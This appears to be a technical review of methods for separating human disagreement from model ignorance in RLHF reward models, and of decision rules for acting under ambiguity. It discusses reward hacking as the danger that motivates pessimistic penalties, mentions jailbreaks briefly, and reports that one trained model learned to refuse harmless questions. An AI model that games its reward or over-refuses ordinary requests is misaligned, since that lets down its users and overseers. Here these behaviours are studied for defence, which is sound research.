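
Lou and colleagues tested URM on unfamiliar inputs by giving it multiplications of random numbers, such as 233 × 6124, each with an answer. The variance was much larger for these than for ordinary prompts from the training data, such as a question about crashes in Android apps. They see this as a useful way to filter out unfamiliar responses, but the variance was supposed to measure disagreement between people. The three answers they print are all correct, and people would hardly disagree about that, so most of the increase must have come from the model's ignorance.

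The ensemble consists of three URMs with different random seeds, initial weights in the new layer and batches of training data. Its main measure of ignorance is the largest gap between any two members' rewards. A second measure, the largest variance that any member outputs, is meant to cover both kinds of uncertainty. Both rose on the multiplications, as the gap should if it measures ignorance. The test was easy, though, because a multiplication also differs from a chat prompt in length, topic and format.

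### PURM

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, learn Gaussians directly from votes. Their model, PURM, outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s for each response. It predicts a vote by averaging the Bradley-Terry formula over the possible differences in score:

P(A preferred to B) = average of 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is Gaussian with mean m(A) − m(B) and variance s(A)² + s(B)²

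If response A's mean score is two points above response B's and neither score has any spread, the model predicts that A wins 88 percent of votes. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.4, the prediction falls to 78 percent. Spread therefore lowers the probability the model gives to votes it predicts correctly and raises the probability it gives to votes it gets wrong, so training narrows the Gaussians of responses whose votes the model predicts correctly and widens the others.

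Sun and colleagues find this intuitive, since a model should be less confident where it makes mistakes. But the model may mispredict a vote because the annotator held a minority view or because the model scored the response wrongly, and with one vote per pair the loss is the same in both cases.

The votes also provide very little information about the overall spread. If a model with no spread is changed so that every response has a standard deviation of 1.4 and every lead is 1.6 times as large, no predicted probability changes by more than about one percentage point. The fixed amount of noise in PURM's likelihood determines the scale in principle, but a developer would need an enormous number of votes to detect the difference.

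PURM doesn't use the standard deviation itself as its measure of uncertainty. Sun and colleagues argue that a wide Gaussian can still be easy to rank if it is far from all the others. They instead measure how much two Gaussians overlap:

overlap = √(2s(A)s(B) / (s(A)² + s(B)²)) × exp(−(m(A) − m(B))² / (4(s(A)² + s(B)²)))

The overlap is 1 for identical Gaussians and close to 0 for distant ones. A response's uncertainty is its average overlap with many other responses.

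This measure depends on the spread, so it has the same problem. In the model without spread, the reward distributions of two responses one point apart don't overlap at all. After the change described above, their overlap is 0.85, although both models predict that the better response wins about 73 percent of the time.

The measure also treats extreme scores as certain. Suppose the other responses have means of −3, 0 and 3, and every standard deviation is 1. A response with a mean of 0 has an average overlap of 0.55, while one with a mean of 6 has an average overlap of 0.11. The second counts as far more certain only because its score is high. This is awkward for a defense against reward hacking, where the main danger is a mistakenly high score.

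Sun and colleagues tested for disagreement by reversing different shares of the training labels. Reversing half of them simulates an evenly divided population, and reversing all of them simulates a unanimous population with the opposite preferences. PURM's average overlap rose until half the labels were reversed and then fell, as a measure of disagreement should. An ensemble of five Bradley-Terry models didn't follow this pattern, which Sun and colleagues count against it. But an ensemble's scatter should measure ignorance, and all five models could have learned that the labels were split, in which case the scatter shouldn't respond to the split.

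The test for ignorance used five datasets unlike the training data: two of mathematics problems, one of legal questions, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. PURM's average overlap was higher on all five than on ordinary chat prompts. The ensemble's uncertainty was about the same on the chat prompts and all five datasets, so it failed this test.

PURM therefore detects both disagreement and ignorance, but it represents them with one number. That number would probably be high for both S, the evenly split response, and U, the poem in an unseen language, so a developer couldn't use it to tell them apart. The two results also may not depend on the learned spread. A model trained on randomly reversed labels has no basis for scoring one response above another, and the same may be true of a model scoring unfamiliar text. If the means move closer together, the Gaussians overlap more even when their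 widths stay the same.

### What gains in training can show

Both groups also used their scores to train language models. In one experiment by Lou and colleagues, a language model wrote several responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and URM ranked them to create pairs for further training. Training on all the pairs made the language model worse, but training on only the half with the lowest uncertainty produced a better model than training with a reward model matched to that language model. In a second experiment, they penalized responses whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold during reinforcement learning. The trained model beat the original in 60.2 percent of comparisons without the penalty. The penalty raised the win rate at all three thresholds tested, and the most lenient threshold gave the highest rate.

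Sun and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model and compared its responses with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, the win rate peaked at 49.1 percent after 640 steps and then declined. With PURM, which subtracted ten times the overlap from each reward, it peaked at 54.7 percent after 960 steps. The best of three ensemble methods reached 50.3 percent. Subtracting the overlap also worked better than subtracting the standard deviation. The model trained with Bradley-Terry rewards learned to refuse harmless questions, such as how much alcohol a person can drink per day, while the PURM-trained model answered them.

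These gains are useful, and they are evidence that rewards with high uncertainty scores are less reliable on average. But a score that mixed disagreement and ignorance completely could produce the same gains, so they aren't evidence that the scores separate the two. Lou and colleagues say that they discard responses with high uncertainty of either kind. If the reward model misjudges most of those responses, filtering will help even if it also removes many that people disagree about. The evaluations in both studies would hardly reflect that loss, because a language model judged the winner and gave a single verdict, which can't show that a filter removed responses a large minority preferred.

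A test of separation would compare two penalties of equal average size, one based on estimated ignorance alone and the other on total uncertainty. The first should remove U but not S. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* does part of what this test requires, estimating disagreement from separate ratings by three simulated annotators. But it then adds ignorance and disagreement into a single discount, so its main result reflects their combined effect. On a ten-by-ten grid, the discount reduced visits to squares with misleading rewards by 94 percent, from about 4,290 to 274. The experiments used grids and simulated robots, not language.

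### Four methods compared

*RewardUQ* compares methods directly, without training a chatbot. It covers four:

- an ensemble of small networks that share one frozen language model
- an ensemble of adapters, which are small sets of added weights that modify the whole language model
- dropout, applied to a reward calculated from how fine-tuning changed a language model's probabilities
- a single linear layer with a Bayesian estimate of the uncertainty in its weights

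The base models ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but the adapters and dropout required too much compute to test above 4 billion. The researchers trained on three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs and evaluated on RewardBench.

Each method gives a response a reward and an interval around it. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones:

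score = CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T)

Here T and F are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and CT and CF count only the confident ones. If a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right, 40 of them confidently, and 20 wrong, 5 of them confidently, its score is 40/84 − 5/36, or about 0.34.

The Bayesian layer had the highest score in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small networks on one dataset. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian layer and the small networks, which leave the language model frozen, did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model on 26 million pairs. They did worse than the adapters and dropout when they started from a general-purpose model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. Since most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, some of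 the differences they found between methods may reflect a poor starting point.

The score measures whether uncertainty predicts mistakes, but not where the uncertainty comes from. *RewardUQ* settles that by assuming that every response has one true reward and that people's votes vary only according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Disagreement then comes only from the voting, and any uncertainty about the reward itself must be ignorance. Lou and colleagues instead assume that the reward itself varies between people.

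The first assumption can fail even with unlimited data. Suppose 73 percent of people rank response A above responses B and C, the other 27 percent rank A last, and 73 percent of all people prefer B to C. A then beats both B and C by 73 to 27. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, if A beats B and B beats C by that margin, A must beat C 88 percent of the time. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the formula's best fit gives A a 66 percent chance against B, B a 66 percent chance against C, and A an 80 percent chance against C. Every member of an ensemble would converge on these figures, so the scatter among members would fall to zero, indicating no ignorance, even though all three figures are wrong.

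### Ensembles, evidential regression and intervals

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares a wider range of methods, including deep evidential regression. The models predict ratings from three datasets, two of helpfulness or overall quality and one of harmfulness. Each method ranks the test items by uncertainty, and the researchers measure how well it predicts the ratings of the half with the lowest uncertainty.

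Their own method, UARM, predicts many quantiles of the rating, which are the values below which given shares of ratings should fall. It then uses held-out ratings to choose an interval that contains the true rating 90 percent of the time. These are some of the results, where R² is the share of the variation in ratings that a method explains and "error" is the average squared error:

| Method | HelpSteer, R² | HelpSteer, error | UltraFeedback, R² | UltraFeedback, error | PKU-SafeRLHF, R² | PKU-SafeRLHF, error |
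|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.357 | 0.611 | 0.563 | 1.481 | 0.850 | 0.173 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.433 | 0.632 | 0.473 | 0.881 | 0.110 |
| Evidential regression | 0.420 | 0.557 | 0.663 | 0.403 | 0.881 | 0.098 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 0.409 | 0.432 | 0.623 | 0.406 | 0.881 | 0.147 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.387 | 0.794 | 0.383 | 0.985 | 0.013 |

UARM did best on every measure. Evidential regression had a smaller error than the ensemble on two datasets and a larger error on HelpSteer, so it is unclear from this comparison which ranks responses better.

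Part of the improvement over a random half comes from which items a method selects. R² equals 1 minus the error divided by the variance of the ratings, so the variance can be calculated from the table. On UltraFeedback, it was about 3.4 for the random half and 1.3 for the half that the ensemble chose. The ensemble's error was 68 percent lower, but the variance was also 62 percent lower. The ensemble had mostly picked items with similar ratings, which are easier to predict.

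Each method is again represented by one number, and UARM's number must include disagreement. An interval that contains 90 percent of people's ratings has to be wide for a divisive response, however well the model predicts those ratings. Pan and colleagues nevertheless treat a wide interval as a sign that the reward is unreliable. Their proof that the intervals are right for individual responses also assumes that ratings have a single peak, which rules out a response like S. The guarantee applies only to responses that resemble the held-out ones, so it does not cover U.

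UARM also uses the interval's width to give uncertain rewards less weight in training, so the size of the width matters as well as its ranking. It estimates the noise's standard deviation by dividing the full width by 1.645. But 90 percent of a Gaussian lies within 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the mean, so the full width is 3.29 standard deviations, and the formula makes the variance four times too large. The abstract says that UARM reduces reward hacking, but the experiments test only rating prediction, and the paper lists broader tests in online training as future work.

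### The missing credal reward model

Nobody seems to have tested a credal reward model. The nearest work by name, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), studies agents that judge actions by their lowest expected value across a set of models, not evaluators that learn from human votes.

The intervals in *RewardUQ* are close to credal sets, though the paper doesn't call them that. If two responses both have a reward of 0, give or take 1, the difference between them could be anything from −2 to 2, so the chance that the first one wins is between 12 and 88 percent. That range is a credal set for the vote. *RewardUQ* compared such limits with actual votes, and all four methods had an average error below 0.01. But the test penalizes a limit only for being on the wrong side of the observed share of votes, so an interval from 0 to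 100 percent would pass. It also averages over many pairs with one label each, so it can't distinguish the split world from the unanimous one.

Löhr and colleagues' method for classifiers, which counts similar training items, is a better candidate. It needs only a trained network's internal representation and the original labels, and a reward model has both. Applying it would take little work and would directly test whether a reward model's representation places U far from the responses that people have judged.

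### When the spread is a portrait of people

Other researchers treat a spread of rewards as a description of the population. In distributional preference learning, Siththaranjan and colleagues give each response a distribution of scores, as a Gaussian reward model does, but they attribute the spread to hidden context, such as who the annotator was or what standard they applied.

The experiment used a dataset with a known source of conflict. Annotators had chosen the more helpful and honest response in one part of the data, and the response that better avoided assisting with harmful requests in the other. The reward model didn't know which part a comparison came from, yet its score distributions showed uncertainty where the two standards conflicted. Many jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, work by making these standards conflict. Penalizing responses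 with wide score distributions greatly reduced how often the reward model preferred a jailbroken response.

This is better evidence about disagreement than a test on unfamiliar inputs, because the experimenters knew where the conflict was. But jailbreak prompts also tend to be unusual, so part of the spread may have come from ignorance rather than disagreement. Even if so, the penalty would have worked just as well.

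A separate distribution for each response also omits who holds which view. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) objects that such a model can't represent an annotator whose identity stays the same across comparisons. Suppose half the population gives response A a score of +1 and the other half gives it −1, and the same is true of B. These two distributions don't show whether the people who like A also like B. If they do, nobody cares which response the chatbot gives, but if they dislike B, everyone cares a lot.

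*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) replaces the Gaussian with a set of quantiles, so opposing groups can appear as separate peaks. Dorka states explicitly that the method models only disagreement. The model predicts quantiles for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, then takes a weighted average of them. Averaging can hide a conflict between qualities. If helpfulness scores cluster around 1 and harmlessness scores around −1, equal weights produce a single peak at 0.

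Zhang and colleagues' results give a reason to represent an evaluator's ignorance more fully. Skywork, a large Bradley-Terry reward model, gave its preferred response an average 84 percent chance of winning when annotators agreed on a winner, and still gave it 76 percent when most of them called the pair a tie. Language-model judges also consistently name a winner where people disagree. Benchmarks that use these judges therefore penalize chatbots that refuse a borderline request or ask what an unclear one means.

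But annotators also disagree for reasons other than taste. In the samples that Zhang and colleagues read by hand, errors such as invented facts played a part in 14 percent of the disagreements in one dataset and 24 percent in the other. Some annotators may have missed these errors. If so, their oversights would look like differences in preference in a spread fitted to the votes.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses an ensemble of reward models to represent disagreement among annotators. For every pair of responses, the share of members that favor A should equal the share of annotators who do, so if 70 percent of annotators prefer A, 70 percent of members should too. Each member represents one coherent point of view and can be used to train its own chatbot. The paper proves that the number of members needs to grow only in proportion to 1/ε to achieve an average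 error of ε, and that leaving out members with extreme views does little harm.

An ordinary ensemble could give the same ten verdicts, but for a different reason. Each member is trained to predict the votes of the whole population, so with enough data all ten should predict 70 percent for A and rank A higher. If three rank B higher, that is a sign of insufficient data. In a pairwise-calibrated ensemble, those three members represent the people who prefer B, and the split should remain however much data is collected.

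The scores alone aren't enough to tell which reading is right. That requires at least a second vote on the same pairs, as with the split and unanimous worlds. Pairwise calibration needs several votes per pair for the same reason.

A developer who wanted both readings could train several pairwise-calibrated ensembles. Differences within each one would then represent people, and differences between them would represent ignorance. In the table, three such ensembles always favor A by 70 percent on average, and the variance is that of a vote counted as 1 for A and 0 for B:

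| Share favoring A in each ensemble | Disagreement | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 70%, 70% | 0.21 | 0 |
| 40%, 70%, 100% | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 10%, 100%, 100% | 0.03 | 0.18 |

With ten members each, this would take thirty reward functions. It would also still miss any error that all three ensembles shared.

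## Decision rules when the evidence does not fix a probability

An evaluator that can tell disagreement from ignorance still needs a rule for acting on the difference. The usual rule, maximizing expected value, treats all 50 percent chances alike. If the evaluator's best guess is that U, the poem in an unseen language, has a 50 percent chance of approval, then releasing U has the same expected value as releasing S, which split a thousand people evenly. Many people don't choose this way, and decision theorists have proposed several rules that would make sense of their choices.

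### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes two urns. Urn I contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and Urn II contains exactly 50 of each. A bet pays $100 if a ball of the chosen color is drawn. Most people don't mind which color they bet on in either urn, but they would rather bet on red from Urn II than on red from Urn I, and likewise for black. No probabilities fit both preferences, because together they imply that red and black each have less than a 50 percent chance in Urn I.

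Such choices violate the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms of rational choice, which imply that a rational person acts as if every event had a probability. Ellsberg's other example directly tests one of these axioms, the "sure-thing principle". An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown ratio. People commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets only adds the same prize for yellow to each bet in the first pair, which shouldn't reverse the preference under the principle.

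Ellsberg attributed the reversal to the "ambiguity" of a person's information, which depends on its amount, type, reliability and unanimity. Ambiguity can be high even when information is plentiful, if the sources conflict. S is like Urn II and U is like Urn I.

These choices may not be reasonable. Howard Raiffa, another decision theorist, thought that people who made them needed more practice with the axioms. A good argument for his view is that someone who may choose the color can toss a coin to pick it, and then has exactly a 50 percent chance of winning with Urn I, whatever is in it. But several sophisticated people, including Savage, kept to their choices after Ellsberg pointed out the conflict with the axioms.

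An evaluator has a reason for caution that the bettors lack. As far as the bettors know, nobody has rigged Urn I. But because of reward hacking, the evaluator tends to overrate the responses that training favors, even if its errors on responses in general average out to zero.

### Six rules

Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, a 1989 paper, gave the best-known account of Ellsberg's choices. Their decision-maker has a closed, convex set C of probability distributions and values an act f at

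J(f) = the lowest expected utility of f under any distribution in C

and picks the act with the highest J. This is maximin expected utility. In the three-color urn, C contains every chance of black from 0 to 2/3. If a prize is worth 1, the bet on red has a value of 1/3 and the bet on black a value of 0. "Red or yellow" has a value of 1/3 and "black or yellow" a value of 2/3. The rule therefore reproduces both common preferences.

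Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person follows this rule for some set C exactly when their preferences satisfy five axioms. Three are standard axioms about ordering, continuity and preferring acts that do better in every state. The fourth, "uncertainty aversion", says that someone indifferent between two acts likes a mixture of them at least as much. A half-and-half mixture of bets on red and black from Urn I illustrates why, since it removes the ambiguity just as the coin toss does. The fifth, "certainty-independence", weakens a classical axiom under which mixing two acts with the same third act leaves the preference between them unchanged. It requires this only when the third act has a constant payoff, because mixing with an uncertain act could hedge one of the two and not the other.

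The theorem's credal set C is derived from a person's choices, so it may reflect the person's caution as well as the evidence. An evaluator instead builds a credal set from data and then applies the rule to it. The theorem supports using the lowest expected value, but it doesn't determine how wide the evaluator's set should be.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz had proposed a less pessimistic rule in 1951. It ranks acts by

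α × (highest expected value) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected value)

where α runs from 0 for complete pessimism to 1 for complete optimism. This α is unrelated to the likelihood threshold used to build credal sets. Any α below one half reproduces Ellsberg's pattern. Ellsberg reported that neither the worst-case rule nor Hurwicz's explains the pattern, but that was for rules applied to bare payoffs. Every bet has the same best payoff, $100, and the same worst, $0. The bets differ only in their expected values across the set.

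Savage proposed minimax regret, also in 1951. Under a given distribution, an act's regret is how much less it is worth than the best available act. The rule picks the act whose largest regret is smallest. In the three-color urn, red and black both have a largest regret of 1/3, so the rule ranks them equally and doesn't explain Ellsberg's pattern.

Minimax regret can also, oddly, rank two acts differently depending on which other acts are available, as Ellsberg mentions. Suppose releasing a response has value 2p − 1, where p is the share of people who approve, and withholding it has value 0. If p could be anything from 0 to 0.9, the largest regret is 1 for releasing and 0.8 for withholding, so the rule selects withholding. Now add the option of showing the response to twice as many people, which doubles the value of releasing it. The largest regret is then 1.6 for withholding, 1 for the original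 release, and 2 for the new option. The rule now selects the original release, even though the only change was adding an option it does not select.

Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, keeps every act that maximizes expected value under at least one distribution in the set. Peter Walley's rule, maximality, rejects an act only if some single alternative has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Both rules can permit several acts, so a decision-maker may need another rule to choose among them.

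The smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, uses a second-order distribution instead of a set. It computes an act's expected value x under each candidate distribution, transforms x with a function φ, and averages the results with the second-order weights. If φ is linear, this is ordinary expected value. If φ is concave, low values of x count for more, so the rule avoids acts whose expected value is uncertain. The model separates the decision-maker's beliefs, represented by the weights, from their caution, represented by φ, while a single set C can't separate the two.

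### Release, withhold or ask

Suppose an evaluator can release a response, withhold it or ask people about it. Releasing has value 2p − 1, the average vote when approval counts as +1 and disapproval as −1. Withholding has value 0. Asking reveals p but subtracts 0.1 from the value of whatever the evaluator does next. The evaluator then takes the better of the other two acts, so asking has value 2p − 1 − 0.1 if p is above one half and −0.1 otherwise. For U, p could be anything from 0 to 1, while for S it is between 0.47 and 0.53.

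| Act | Lowest value | Highest value | Average, uniform p | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release U | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Withhold U | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ask about U | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Release S | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Withhold S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Ask about S | −0.1 | −0.04 | −0.085 | 0.1 |

Asking about U has an average payoff of 0.15. Releasing has an average payoff of 0.5 in the half of cases where p is above one half, and the other half contribute nothing, so the overall average is 0.25 before subtracting the fee of 0.1.

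The rules agree that asking about S is a waste. Even if p turned out to be 0.53, the evaluator would have paid 0.1 to gain 0.06. They disagree about U:

| Rule | U | S |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, uniform p | Ask | Release or withhold |
| Maximin expected utility | Withhold | Withhold |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | Ask | Release or withhold |
| Minimax regret | Ask | Release or withhold |
| E-admissibility | Any of the three | Release or withhold |
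| Maximality | Any of the three | Release or withhold |

Under maximin, the evaluator withholds U without asking, because if people dislike the poem, the evaluator will have paid the fee and still have to withhold it. It would do the same if the fee were a thousandth as large, and in some problems an evaluator using maximin even turns down free information. Under minimax regret, the evaluator asks about U, because its regret is then at most the fee, while releasing or withholding the poem without asking risks a regret of 1. Under Hurwicz's rule, the evaluator withholds U if α is below 0.1, releases it if α is above 0.9, and asks in between. It does not ask about S for any α.

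Whether asking is E-admissible depends on which distributions over the approval rate p the set contains. If each distribution puts all its probability on a single rate, asking is never the best act, because an evaluator that already knew p would save the fee. Asking is still maximal, because releasing is worse than asking at low rates and withholding is worse at high ones. If the set also contains blends of these distributions, as a convex set must, it includes the uniform distribution, under which asking is best. An interval of probabilities for a single vote isn't enough to determine whether asking is best, because an equal blend of "everyone approves" and "nobody approves" gives a single vote the same even odds as a known even split. Asking is worth 0.4 under the blend but −0.1 under the even split.

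For the smooth model, a convenient choice is φ(x) = −e^(−x/β), where a smaller β means more caution. Ranking acts by the average of φ is then the same as ranking them by

−β log(average of e^(−x/β))

With uniform weights on p, this rule requires asking about U if β is above about 0.19 and withholding U otherwise. It requires withholding S at every β.

An evaluator that describes S and U with the same Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1) must treat them alike under any of these rules, because the rule receives the same input for both. Suppose half of all responses are like S and half like U, and p is uniform within each range. This evaluator earns an average of 0 per response if it asks about neither kind and 0.0325 if it asks about both. An evaluator that can distinguish them asks only about U and earns an average of 0.075.

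An evaluator that maximizes ordinary expected value can get this benefit without a credal set. With a flat Beta distribution for U and a narrow one for S, it will ask about U and not about S. In this example, separating disagreement from ignorance matters more than the choice between a distribution and a set. A set matters when there is no good reason to weight the possible values of p in any particular way, but the evaluator must then choose between decision rules that disagree about U.

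### One formula behind the usual penalties

Developers who train language models against uncertain rewards rarely describe their methods in these terms. They train an ensemble of reward models and use the mean score, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are limits or approximations of one formula.

Reinforcement learning usually maximizes the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained model and the original one. A large β therefore keeps the trained model close to the original. Hahami and colleagues ask which single number should replace the reward r when the evaluator has a distribution p(r) over it. They imagine an adversary who replaces p with a worse distribution Q, but pays β times the divergence of Q from p. The adversary minimizes

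(average of r under Q) + β × KL(Q ‖ p)

The best Q is proportional to p(r) × e^(−r/β), which shifts weight toward low rewards. Write C for the average of e^(−r/β) under p, which is the constant that makes Q add up to one. Then log(Q/p) = −r/β − log C. The divergence is the average of this under Q, so β times the divergence equals −(average of r under Q) − β log C. Adding the average of r cancels the first term and leaves the effective reward

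−β log(average of e^(−r/β) under p)

This is the same expression as in the smooth model above, with rewards in place of expected values. As β grows, the adversary can change less and the expression approaches the mean. As β shrinks toward zero, it approaches the lowest reward that p allows, which for an ensemble is the lowest member's score. In between, it can be expanded as

mean − variance/(2β) + (third central moment)/(6β²) − …

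For a Gaussian, every term after the variance is zero, so the mean minus variance/(2β) is exact. For other distributions it is an approximation.

The approximation can be very bad. If eight of ten ensemble members give a response a score of 1 and the other two give it −1, the mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64.

| β | Exact effective reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
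| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −0.68 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

At β = 0.1, the Gaussian formula gives −2.6, far below the lowest member's score. (Hahami and colleagues get −2.96 because they divide by nine instead of ten when computing the variance.) They point out that no distribution over the members' scores could justify such a low value. If all ten members gave another response a score of −2, the Gaussian formula would wrongly rank that response higher, although every member scores it at least one point lower. This violates the axiom of preferring acts that do better in every state, which maximin and the exact formula both satisfy.

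At β = 1 and β = 0.5, the Gaussian formula has the opposite error: it isn't pessimistic enough. The two dissenting members skew the distribution toward low scores, and a variance can't represent that skew.

Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the Gaussian formula as a default for small ensembles, because a handful of members gives very poor estimates of the higher terms. Developers can avoid estimating those terms by applying the exact formula directly to the members' scores, and the result can never fall below the lowest score. But this result is too optimistic on average when the ensemble is small, and at low β it depends heavily on a single low score. For distributions with very long tails, Hahami and colleagues suggest averaging only the worst outcomes instead.

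Hahami and colleagues also present 1/(2β) as a principled value for the variance multiplier, which developers would otherwise have to tune. That claim depends on using the same β to limit both the trained model's drift and the adversary. They say that β plays a distinct role in each case and that they use a single value for simplicity. A developer who distrusts the reward model and also wants to stay close to the original language model would want a large β to limit drift and a small one to limit the adversary.

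Pessimism is also a choice, justified by the risk of reward hacking rather than by probability theory. Hahami and colleagues derive a second formula by treating the reward as evidence that a response is optimal and taking a Bayesian average over the uncertainty. In this formula, β log(average of e^(r/β)), uncertainty raises the reward. At β = 1, the response with two dissenting members gets 0.81, compared with 0.18 under the pessimistic formula.

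Both formulas treat disagreement and ignorance alike unless the developer separates them beforehand. If p(r) is the total spread of scores, S and U both have mean 0 and variance 1, and at β = 1 both receive −0.5. If p(r) contains only the means of the three ensemble members from the earlier example, S receives 0 and U receives about −0.31. Hahami and colleagues say the variance is useful here only if it tracks ignorance. Even then, the effective reward is a single number that makes U less likely to be produced and does not represent the option of asking.

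### Mixing the worst case with the best guess

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, considered the pure worst case too conservative. It gives mediocre results everywhere, they argue, and depends on getting the set of reward functions exactly right. They therefore train a language model to maximize

λ × (performance under a best-guess reward) + (1 − λ) × (performance under the worst reward in the set)

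This rule is close to the behavior Ellsberg described in the summary of his paper, where he wrote that many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates indicate. The rule is equivalent to maximin over a smaller set, in which every distribution has moved partway toward the best guess. In the earlier choice, with the uniform distribution as the best guess, following the rule would mean asking about U whenever λ is above 0.4.

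The set consists of five outputs, or "heads", that share one eight-billion-parameter language model. Each head gives a mean and a standard deviation, and the best guess comes from the head with the smallest standard deviation. Yan and colleagues compared values of λ on benchmarks that included school mathematics, general knowledge and commonsense reasoning. After 200 training steps, average accuracy was 0.99 percent higher with λ = 0.4 than with the best guess alone, and 1.40 percent higher with λ = 0.6. After 800 steps, the gains were 2.42 and 2.03 percent. Between steps 200 and 800, training on the best guess alone made the language model being trained worse at some tasks.

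Taking the best guess from the head with the smallest standard deviation is questionable. The heads are trained with the same kind of loss as one version of URM, which pushes every standard deviation toward zero. The smallest one may therefore reflect how much training shrank it rather than how reliable that head's estimate is for the response.

A further experiment by Yan and colleagues suggests another reason why taking the worst case helps. They replaced the heads' scores with random numbers and trained for 200 steps. Performance fell most when the reward was a single random number, less when it was the lowest of five, and least when it was always zero. The lowest of five random numbers varies about a third less than a single one, so it changes the language model less. The random scores carried no information about quality, yet taking the minimum still limited the damage. Part of the benefit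 in the main experiment may likewise come from a weaker training signal, which a developer could get without an ensemble.

### Regret in place of value

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) apply minimax regret to the same problem in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For each prompt, they assume that the true rewards differ from the reward model's scores by at most δ in total across all possible responses. Whereas a worst-case method maximizes the lowest possible average reward, their method minimizes the largest possible regret, which is the shortfall in average reward from the best choice of responses under the same true rewards.

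To see how the two differ, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and δ is 2. The language model can divide its probability among the three responses.

| Probabilities | Average score | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 100% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| A 75%, B 25% | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| A 50%, B 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The worst-case method chooses the even split. Its penalty is δ times the largest probability given to any response, which favors spreading probability out regardless of which response has the highest score. The regret method puts 75 percent on A and 25 percent on B. With this split, the model loses 0.75 by having put too little on A if A is two points better than its score, and the same amount by having put too little on B if B is two points better than its score.

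The regret method generally gives extra probability to responses that score well but that the language model rarely produces. In training, it does this by adding a bonus to the reward, whereas the usual ensemble methods subtract a penalty. The bonus needs no extra models, and it grows as the language model drifts from the original.

Wang and colleagues trained a language model with half a billion parameters against a small reward model and measured its progress with a larger one, which they call "gold". The two reward models agreed on 85.7 percent of pairs. These are the highest gold scores that each method reached, as improvements over the original language model:

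| Method | Peak improvement |
|---|---|
| Regret, with shared bonus and growing δ | 1.43 |
| GRPO, no defense | 1.27 |
| PPO, no defense | 1.20 |
| Regret, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 |
| Worst case | 0.79 |

GRPO and PPO are standard training algorithms. The worst-case method and both ensembles did worse than no defense, so pessimism can do harm. The simpler regret method also did worse than GRPO, so changing the rule from value to regret wasn't enough. Improving on GRPO also required sharing the bonus among several responses and letting δ grow.

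The comparison has other limits. The gold scores come from a reward model, not from people, and Wang and colleagues also used that model to tune their method's settings. None of the runs included the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. The worst-case method was also crude, because it used the same δ for every response to a prompt. It couldn't subtract more from U than from S, as maximin would with a wide credal set for U and a narrow one for S. The regret method used the same δ, so the experiment is evidence about the two rules for an evaluator that can't identify which responses it is more ignorant about.

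Wang and colleagues also proved that the regret method achieves at least as much true reward as the worst-case method if the reward model ranks all the responses correctly. This assumption removes most of the problem, because if the ranking were always correct, the best policy would put all the probability on the top response, without hedging. The regret method therefore has the advantage under this assumption because it hedges less. The theorem does not cover cases where a bad response has the highest score, which is when reward hacking occurs.

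### Deciding with a credal set

Löhr and colleagues combine a decision rule with the credal sets described earlier, which widen when few training examples resemble the input. Their rule is maximin with an added aversion to rare disasters. For each act, it averages only the losses above a threshold under each distribution in the set, then chooses the act whose highest average is lowest. One setting controls how much of the tail of bad outcomes counts, and the likelihood threshold controls how wide the set is. If the first setting counts all outcomes, the rule becomes ordinary maximin. If the set also shrinks to a single distribution, the rule becomes expected value.

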